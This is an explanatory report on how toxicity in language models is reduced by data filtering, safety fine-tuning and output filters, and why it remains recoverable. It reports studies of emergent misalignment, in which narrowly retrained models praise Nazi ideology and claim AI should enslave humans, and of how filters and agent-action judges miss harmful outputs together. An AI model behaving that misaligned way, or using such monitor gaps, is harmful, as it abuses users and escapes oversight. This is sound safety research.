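The model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model without any correction, but less toxic when both received the same correction. After weak steering, for example, it scored 16.25 on ToxiGen and the clean model scored 36.30. Above 10% 4chan text, steering became less effective again, but the results were still better than the clean model's. For DPO and supervised fine-tuning, the best share of 4chan text was between 10% and 15%.

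Strong steering damages the language, especially that of the 4chan model. A rise in loss from 2.62 to 3.23 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by almost half. A fairer comparison is between settings with a similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model under medium steering is still much less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, scoring 8.19 against 19.82. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same two settings score 14.28 and 13.33, so the 4chan model no longer has an advantage. The researchers also used ToxiGen texts to measure how well each head recognises toxicity, which may have favoured their method on that test. The DPO result is stronger evidence, because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half as high at almost the same loss.

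It's uncertain how far this applies to commercial models, which are much larger and learn from hundreds of times more text. A larger model has more dimensions and trains on more toxic text in total, even after filtering, so its concept of toxicity may already be clear enough. 4chan posts also differ from C4 in slang, topics and format, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of toxicity. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right share of toxic text by experiment.

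### Knowledge and propensities

Maini and colleagues also found that filtering alone could make models less safe. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data, then gave them the same safety fine-tuning, after which all of them almost always refused harmful requests. Next they trained the models on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken earlier safety training. Afterward, the model pretrained on only the safest pages complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model pretrained on unfiltered data.

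Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%. Invented dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and texts explaining why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. These figures measure compliance with harmful requests, including requests for malware, so they are weak evidence of how often a model is abusive. The five-point rise from filtering comes from a single comparison, though it is in the same direction as Li and colleagues' results.

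O'Brien and colleagues had much more success with biology. They filtered out 8% to 9% of documents and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Filtering left the models with little knowledge of biological threats, and they still had much less than unfiltered models after up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. It did not reduce their general abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with the findings on toxicity by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, an explanation they acknowledge is speculative. Knowledge of how to alter a virus is precise and comes from a few documents, so a model that isn't trained on them can't work it out. A propensity, such as being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires no precise facts and can emerge from all kinds of text. Filtering would then remove the knowledge, but a model might need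 some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

Several results fit this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) covers another propensity, the tendency of a model to act against its users' or developers' interests. Filtering out text about AI gave small gains beyond those from adding positive examples, and the gains from filtering largely disappeared after later training.

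But Coalson and colleagues' comparison and the first row of Li and colleagues' table both show that filtering reduces toxicity in base models. So propensities depend on the data, and the explanation can at most address whether the reduction lasts or helps with later training. The boundary also isn't sharp. A model can't use a coded antisemitic phrase it has never read, so filtering might well remove some specific kinds of hate.

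Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical and biological knowledge from pretraining data and then taught the models to refuse questions about it. The models learned to refuse these questions at least as well as unfiltered models when the filter had removed only the relevant tokens, but learned poorly when it had removed whole documents. Both filters targeted knowledge, so the difference between knowledge and propensities cannot be all that determines whether filtering helps.

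Rathi and Radford suggest a more specific reason why toxicity is different. A filtered model can refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words, but toxic text consists largely of familiar ones. A model trained without hateful pages will still have seen "vermin" in articles about pest control, and it can't infer from the word alone that calling the neighbours vermin is abuse. This would explain why filtered models are bad at recognising toxicity but can still produce it.

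Nobody has yet tested these explanations by filtering toxicity and technical knowledge separately from the same data and training otherwise identical models on each version. Whether to remove toxic text also depends partly on what happens to a model after its release. Keeping some of it may benefit a company that controls all later training and runs the model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can remove the correction, and without it Li and colleagues' 4chan model was more toxic than the model trained without 4chan text.

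## Why does safety fine-tuning leave toxic behaviour recoverable?

Data filtering leaves some toxic text in the training data, so developers rely on later training to make a model polite. That training makes toxic replies much rarer but does not erase the model's ability to write them, and further training or an unfamiliar situation can bring some of them back.

### How safety fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. People, or another model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the tokens of the answer count:

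loss = −Σ log P(answer token | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

For the nasty note to the neighbours, a developer would add the request to the training set, paired with a firm but decent complaint as the answer. The training set has no hateful notes marked as wrong, so hateful notes become less likely only because the decent answer becomes more likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses bad answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. After supervised fine-tuning, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give every answer a number r that fits these choices:

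P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 2, it is 88%. The language model then writes many answers, and the training program adjusts its parameters to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. Without this penalty, the model could start producing strange text that the reward model scores incorrectly.

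Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible solution to this problem:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An exponential is never zero, so every answer that was possible before RLHF remains possible afterwards. Suppose that just before RLHF the model still writes "vermin" 40% of the time after a hostile opening about the neighbours, and the reward for "vermin" is 2 lower than for any other word. With β = 0.5, the ideal solution divides the odds of "vermin" by e⁴, or about 55, and its probability falls to 1.2%. A larger reward gap or a smaller β would lower the probability further, but never to zero.

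Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- x is the prompt, y_w the answer that people preferred and y_l the one they rejected.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it.
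- β again sets the price of moving away from the frozen copy.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

Let x be the request for a nasty note, y_w a firm complaint about the noise, and y_l an attack on the family's origins, and let β = 0.5. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After some training, the complaint might be twice as probable as before and the attack a quarter as probable. The expression inside σ is then 0.5 × log 2 − 0.5 × log ¼ = 1.04. σ(1.04) = 0.74, so the loss has fallen to −log 0.74 = 0.30.

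The size of the next adjustment is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.26. DPO therefore makes smaller and smaller adjustments for a pair that the model already ranks correctly, even though the attack still has a quarter of its old probability.

The choice between these preference methods seems to matter little for toxicity. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on the same data with DPO or one of three other methods, including standard RLHF, and found hardly any difference. The pretraining data may matter more, since in Li and colleagues' experiment DPO worked better on the model whose pretraining data included some 4chan posts.

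### What DPO changes inside a model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, an early study of what DPO does to a model's parameters, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. It was right 94% of the time. The probe amounts to a direction in the model's activity that represents toxicity.

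Each layer of GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 small units called neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activity, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds to the text. Lee and colleagues picked the 128 vectors closest to the probe's direction and checked which words they made more likely. Many promoted swearwords, and others promoted words such as "idiots", "losers" and "disgrace". Subtracting one of these vectors while the model wrote lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that the vectors help cause toxic output.

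For DPO, the researchers used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. GPT-2's ordinary continuation was the preferred answer, and a toxic one they produced with PPLM was the rejected answer. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score had fallen to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that are especially likely to lead to toxic text. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

But DPO left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Many tiny changes in the earlier layers had together shifted the model's activity so that the toxic neurons responded less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic vectors without deleting them. They suspect this happened because the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy favours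 many small changes over a few large ones.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, confirmed that the vectors hardly change but found the rest of the explanation incomplete. In GPT-2 medium and three newer base models, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity and left everything else unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, this should have produced most of the reduction in toxicity.

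| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

(The scores for GPT-2 differ from Lee and colleagues' because Yang and colleagues used another toxicity classifier.)

Most of the reduction came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the model away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, so the net reduction was modest. Part of it came from increased activity in neurons whose vectors point away from toxicity. When the researchers copied the shifts of all the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into the original models, toxicity fell below the level reached with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in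 Llama and Gemma.

So DPO seems to counteract toxicity without removing it, but there is no small set of toxic neurons that a developer could cut out. Both studies used relatively small models and no more than 24,576 preference pairs of a single kind. Commercial safety training is longer and more varied, and may change a model more deeply.

### Later training on harmless data

If safety depends on a delicate balance of small changes, almost any further training might disturb it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 7B on data that a well-meaning customer might use. The data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests and helpful answers. Before and after training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded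 the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst grade.

| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Adding refusal examples to the customer's data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of reply to about 20% to 22% of the requests when 250 to 1,000 of these examples were mixed into Alpaca.

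Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may work against its training to be harmless. Lee's and Yang's results fit the first explanation, though neither group tested how ordinary later training affects the shifts they found. Both models are now old, but Maini and colleagues saw a similar loss of safety in 2025. Their figures and those in the table measure compliance with harmful requests and are weak evidence of abuse.

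### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training on bad examples can also cause harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws without warning of them. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give violent advice and claim that AI should enslave humans in reply to harmless questions unrelated to programming. The researchers first reported this in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

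On eight selected questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content.

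The 20% is probably too high as a general estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions because the answers were interesting, and that 48 questions fixed in advance gave only 6%.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on deliberately bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair, and all of these copies became broadly misaligned. To find the cause, they compared the activity of 2.1 million internal features before and after the training. Among the features whose activity rose most, the one with the strongest influence on misalignment represented abusive, morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Suppressing it made the retrained models behave much better, and its activity alone separated every misaligned model they examined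 from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them nasty. Training on bad answers makes the model more likely to act as a character who would give them, and so to show the rest of that character's behaviour. The feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the researchers' ordinary tests found nothing until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

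Reversing the effect took far fewer examples than causing it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o version trained on 6,000 insecure programs and retrained it on secure ones. After 35 steps with four examples each, or about 140 examples (the paper gives 120), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original level even after 180 steps. Even so, the polite behaviour had evidently survived the bad training, much as toxic behaviour survives safety training.

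Other explanations remain open. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists the persona theory alongside theories based on implied intention and on the training process itself, and notes that nobody has tested them against each other under the same conditions. One result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) fits the persona theory. A model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer them afterwards, so the outcome depends partly on what the model already contains.

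It's also unclear how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure and on secure code, twice each, and had them complete 240 sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1's completion described ending the friendship after training on secure code, but hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. Only this model and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were clearly worse after insecure code in both runs. Three others were worse in one run, and seven in neither.

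Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned the programming task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would help, because their model was still improving at the task when misalignment set in. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Betley and colleagues studied a model with 32 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw no consistent effect at that size. A developer would still have to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

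Much of what these studies count as misalignment isn't toxic output. A model can politely express a wish for power or suggest a quick fraud. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, one of them abusive and toxic content, with about 400 prompts for each. They applied it to eight models and 13 sets of training data and found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in very different ways. A misalignment rate of 20% is therefore a poor guide to how often a model insults or threatens anyone.

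### Gaps in what fine-tuning covers

Safety fine-tuning can also fail without any later training, when a conversation differs too much from the examples the model learned from.

The gap that researchers have measured best is between languages. Jain and colleagues collected 425,000 passages in 17 languages, mostly from the web, and used the first half of each as a prompt. They tested 62 models on a sample of 5,000 prompts per language and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective. Multilingual models tended to be more toxic in languages with less training text. The difference was small for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged 0.197 in the languages with the most training text and 0.216 in those with the least. The open model BLOOMZ 7B1 averaged 0.182 and 0.222. Hindi and Czech had some of the highest scores, Russian and Dutch the lowest.

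These comparisons depend on Perspective being equally strict in every language, which it isn't. Jain and colleagues mention that it is biased against German, for example. They were also limited to languages that Perspective supports, so even their "low-resource" languages, such as Indonesian, have a fair amount of text online.

Later studies of smaller languages have mixed results. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tested models in the languages of Singapore and found that they wrote hateful tweets most often in Singlish, Malay and Tamil. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3%). Some of those 35 may be errors of translation or grading. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) compared 13 models from 2025 and 2026 in ten languages and found 24.5%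 unsafe replies in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap was at most one percentage point. The last two studies used many kinds of harmful requests, so they don't settle whether toxicity varies by language. But they suggest that the largest developers have mostly closed the language gap and that it persists in some smaller open models.

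Toxic behaviour can return when someone adapts a model. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists loss of safety after fine-tuning across languages among the known risks.

Much less is known about long conversations, because Lee, Qi, Jain and their colleagues all tested models on single prompts. Jain and colleagues' prompts averaged about 400 tokens, far longer than the half-sentences of RealToxicityPrompts, and drew more toxicity from GPT-3.5 Turbo than earlier collections had. They think length is a likely reason. This is plausible, because a long quarrel gives a model more hostility to imitate than one rude sentence. However, a long web page differs from a conversation, so these results can't replace a test with many turns.

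Role-play is difficult because the model has to keep a character's contempt inside the story, and developers can't simply train it to refuse. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature also responds strongly to some prompts to adopt a character, so a fictional role can activate the same feature as bad training data. Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 with requests for an extremist's voice show that developers still struggle with such cases.

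Fine-tuning can miss indirect insults because a preference method can discourage only what the people or models choosing between answers recognise as bad. If they see nothing wrong with "How brave of her to apply", the model being trained gets no signal to avoid it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a test in 28 languages in which models that graded text had trouble with bias and microaggressions (small slights against members of a group). Jain and colleagues warn that preference data made by models may contain too little veiled toxicity for the same reason.

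### Everyday toxicity and partial answers

Fine-tuned models can retain toxic behaviour without showing it often. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281, and fine-tuned models scored clearly lower. The three least toxic models were all chat models, with scores between 0.078 and 0.091, while the three most toxic were base models at about 0.33. The researchers had chosen half of the prompts for their toxicity, and scores were lower when they used translated messages from real chatbot users. The study of everyday exchanges with ChatGPT also found hardly any toxic replies.

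Ordinary users of a hosted chatbot can't retrain it, so the experiments on later training matter more to companies that adapt a model for their own product and to the developer, whose updates often involve further training. A model that passed its safety tests may need testing again after an update, even one that only concerned programming.

Developers have also changed what they want a model to do in place of a toxic reply. A flat refusal is easy to teach and check, but the user with the noisy neighbours gets no note. A safe partial answer would complain firmly about the noise and leave out the family's origins. Evaluations increasingly accept such answers. Domingues and colleagues count either a refusal or a safe response as a success on prompts about abuse. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human graders, refusals in most languages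 came with reasons or ethical alternatives.

Partial answers are harder to grade, because someone has to read what the model wrote. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) examined replies to women who described coercive control, a pattern of domination and intimidation, and asked for a letter. Models refused less often in Catalan, French and Spanish than in English, but their replies in those three languages more often helped the woman recognise what was happening to her. Developers who counted only refusals would have tried to fix the languages with the most useful replies. Counting refusals can also miss toxic text, because some replies contain both an insult and a refusal.

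## What does an output filter catch, and what does it miss?

Safety fine-tuning doesn't prevent every toxic reply, so many services also check the model's text with an output filter. Good filters catch most openly abusive replies, but they also block some harmless ones and do worse when the harm depends on context.

An output filter takes in a reply, often together with the user's message, and produces a toxicity score. A reply that scores above the operator's threshold triggers an action. With a threshold of 0.7, a note about the neighbours' noise might score 0.2 and go through, while one that attacks their origins might score 0.9. The service could then show a standard refusal, have the model try again or send the text to a person for review. Some filters have a middle category. Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight filters from Alibaba, labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the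 operator decides what to do with the controversial cases.

### Three ways to build a filter

The traditional filter is a small classifier that developers train on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that such a classifier never receives the written policy and has to infer the rules from the examples. It is fast and needs little compute, but the developer has to collect new labels and retrain it whenever the rules change. If a company decides to allow quoted slurs in history lessons, its filter will keep blocking them until the company retrains it.

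OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 to avoid this delay. Its two open-weight models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, take a written policy and a text, then reason step by step before classifying the text. A developer only has to edit the policy to allow the quoted slurs. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and often starts a launch with strict rules that it adjusts as it learns more about the risks.

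A new policy takes effect immediately, but the model may not apply it correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test with several policies at a time, in which an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger model was right 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these figures, because one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. With five policies, for example, 86% accuracy on each would give about 47% overall if the errors were independent.

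Researchers usually compare filters by their F1 score, which combines recall (the share of toxic texts that the filter catches) with precision (the share of flagged texts that really are toxic):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI measured an F1 of 79.9 out of 100 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model on ToxicChat, a collection of messages that users sent to an open chatbot. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) gave the model a different policy and measured 74.0 in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*. The policy's wording may explain part of the gap, though other settings probably differed too. In the same comparison, a version of Qwen3Guard with only 4 billion parameters scored 83.1, although the researchers counted its "controversial" label in whichever way gave the higher score. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of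 thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

The third design is a probe of the language model's internal activity, like the one that Lee and colleagues trained to recognise toxicity in GPT-2. The model has to compute this activity anyway in order to write, so a probe adds very little work. A separate filter adds its own running time to the model's, whereas a probe runs alongside:

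delay with a separate filter = model time + filter time

delay with a probe = the longer of model time and probe time

In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), the probes took less than a millisecond, while the model took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its text. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that separate filters with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds, while a probe that shared the model's computation took 4 milliseconds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google describes probes that it runs on its Gemini models. OpenAI has used similar classifiers since GPT-5.6. Both companies introduced them to detect when people misuse the models for cyberattacks.

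Probes can be as accurate as much larger filters, but they depend heavily on their training data. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, attached a probe with 35 million parameters to a small Llama model. It reached an F1 of 84.5 on ToxicChat when trained on other ToxicChat messages, but only 72.9 when trained on a different safety dataset. The lower score was still slightly above the 70.8 for WildGuard, a separate filter with 7 billion parameters. A company that adds a probe to a new product should expect a score closer to the lower figure until it has examples from its own users. It also has to train a new probe for each model, and a business that rents a model from another company usually has no access to the internal activity that a probe reads.

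A probe may also detect a text's topic rather than its purpose. For *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), Schwarz trained simple probes on five models to recognise harmful requests, and they were almost perfect on ordinary test data. Schwarz then tried them on 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic. At thresholds fixed beforehand, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. After training on such pairs, the probes could tell the two kinds apart in the three models where Schwarz tried this. The study tested only requests, but a probe that checks replies could have the same trouble telling an antisemitic slogan from a history lesson that quotes it.

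### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the score at which a filter blocks an output catches more toxic outputs but also blocks more harmless ones. If a service produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are toxic, a strict filter will catch more of those 1,000 than a lenient one, but it will also block more of the 999,000 harmless outputs.

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic replies caught | 95% | 80% |
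| Share of harmless replies blocked | 1% | 0.1% |
| Toxic replies that reach users | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless replies blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocked replies that are toxic | 8.7% | 44.5% |

The strict filter lets through a quarter as many toxic replies as the lenient one, but a product team may still prefer the lenient one. To stop 150 more toxic replies, the strict filter blocks 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 60 for each. People who lose a recipe or half an essay for no visible reason may stop using the product. Staff who review blocked replies would also spend most of their time on harmless text, because fewer than one in ten of the replies the strict filter blocks are toxic.

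The strict filter is worth using only if one toxic reply does more harm than 60 wrongful blocks. Most people would accept 60 wrongful blocks to stop a reply that encourages suicide, but probably not to stop a mild insult. A developer can therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of toxic output.

The right threshold also depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are toxic. If 10,000 of the million outputs were toxic, the strict filter would block about six more harmless replies for each additional toxic one. If only 100 were toxic, it would block about 600 more for each. A threshold that suits a role-play service with many hostile scenes may be far too strict for a homework assistant.

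For the same reason, F1 scores can be misleading. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, the strict filter would have an F1 of 97 and the lenient one 89. On the million outputs above, the strict filter's F1 would fall to 16 and the lenient filter's to 57. Both calculations use the same catch rates and false positive rates, and differ only in the share of toxic texts.

A filter's false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts it is tested on, because some are harder to recognise as harmless than others. *Harmful Intent* set the threshold of ShieldGemma, a filter from Google, so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests when the harmless ones were everyday instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones sounded dangerous. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% in both cases, so not every filter has this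 weakness.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared several public filters on the same texts. The table gives F1 scores for model replies, with averages over five languages (French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese) in the third column. The last two columns give the share of prompts that each filter flagged in two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful, PHTest and the hardest thousand from OR-Bench.

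| Filter | F1, English | F1, five other languages | PHTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 83.7 | 82.5 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 80.8 | 79.0 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta), 12 billion | 68.1 | 60.1 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The two filters with high F1 scores flagged most of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. Llama Guard 4 flagged few of them but was much worse at recognising unsafe replies. The researchers sell a competing filter that flagged 7.2% of the same prompts, so they had an interest in showing this weakness. The collections are also deliberately difficult, and few ordinary users write such prompts. Still, flagging rates of 80% or 90% suggest that the two filters react strongly to alarming words.

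### Checking a reply while it streams

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. If the filter waits for the finished reply, the service has to either keep the user waiting or risk showing them toxic text before the filter has checked it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls this period of risk an exposure window. Checking after every token shortens the window, but then the filter has to judge fragments such as "The family upstairs is", which could end in "lovely" or "vermin".

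Checking a reply as it streams, rather than after it is finished, lowers accuracy somewhat. With 8 billion parameters and the stricter treatment of controversial text, Qwen3Guard's version for finished replies had an average F1 score of 83.6 across six test sets, and its streaming version had 80.4.

Checking a reply repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless replies and the errors were independent, a harmless reply would have about a 2% chance of being flagged at least once in 20 checks. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard therefore treats a reply as unsafe only after two flags in a row.

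Kavumba and colleagues measured how quickly this version reacts, using 813 unsafe replies in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. It flagged 89.9% of the replies by the end of that sentence and 2.2% later, and it missed 7.9%. Even a reply flagged by the end of that sentence can do damage, because the user may already have read most of an abusive sentence.

One solution is to hold back each sentence until the filter has checked it. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a filter that checks one sentence while the model writes the next, so the user hardly notices a delay after the first sentence. They compared it with other filters on BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers. The table gives the share of unsafe replies each filter had flagged by the end of a given sentence, and the share of harmless replies it flagged at any point.

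| Filter | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 6 | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 76.3% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 7.9% |
| WildGuard | 77.9% | 82.5% | 92.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, finished-reply version | 72.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 64.6% | 76.6% | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with instructions to judge safety | 64.7% | 77.9% | 92.8% | 24.6% |
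| Llama Guard 4 | 47.4% | 56.4% | 78.8% | 6.4% |

Some of these replies start harmlessly, so a filter that flags nothing in the first sentence isn't always late. The false alarms are a more serious problem. Even the lowest rates in the last column are 6% to 8%, far above the strict filter's 1% in the example. Ordinary conversations would probably produce fewer false alarms than a safety test set, though. Longer chunks give the filter more context, but they either delay the text or let the user see more of it before the filter checks it. NVIDIA's filtering software, NeMo Guardrails, checks 200 tokens at a time by default.

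Kavumba and colleagues tried a different approach, in which the filter predicts how the reply will end. For each partial reply in the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each, and a filter scored the results:

risk of a partial reply = average harm score of its 16 completed versions

In the earlier example of the noisy neighbours, "vermin" followed the hostile opening 40% of the time, so the unfinished sentence "The family upstairs is" would have a risk of about 0.4, even though it contains nothing toxic yet. A service that stopped there would prevent the insult, but 60% of the time it would cut off a sentence that was going to end harmlessly.

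The resulting filter, StreamGuard, flagged 92.6% of the 813 unsafe replies on time and missed 4.9%, compared with 7.9% for Qwen3Guard. In another test, the two filters flagged a similar share of harmless replies (4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard). However, StreamGuard learned from harm scores produced by Qwen3Guard's finished-reply version, and the 813 replies came from Qwen3Guard's developers, so the test may have favoured StreamGuard.

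### Combining filters

If one filter misses 5% of toxic replies, adding another that also misses 5% might seem to reduce the misses to 0.25%. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Two filters that each miss 5% of toxic replies will together miss 5% × 5% = 0.25% only if their errors are independent, meaning that the second filter is no more likely to fail on the replies the first missed than on any others. Two or three of every 1,000 toxic replies would then get through. If both filters miss exactly the same replies, 50 get through, as many as with one filter.

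Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two filters miss the same action, using filters that block or allow an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. Only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, almost exactly what independent errors would produce.

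These figures imply a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges' errors. For two filters with the same miss rate p and correlation φ,

P(both miss) = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

If their misses had a correlation of 0.43, two filters that each miss 5% would both miss about 2.3%, or 23 of the 1,000 toxic replies. The correlation may be different for toxic text, but two filters trained on similar examples will probably miss some of the same replies. Combining different kinds of filters doesn't guarantee independent misses either. In a set of cases where each of Yang's filters missed a large share, the misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway to independence.

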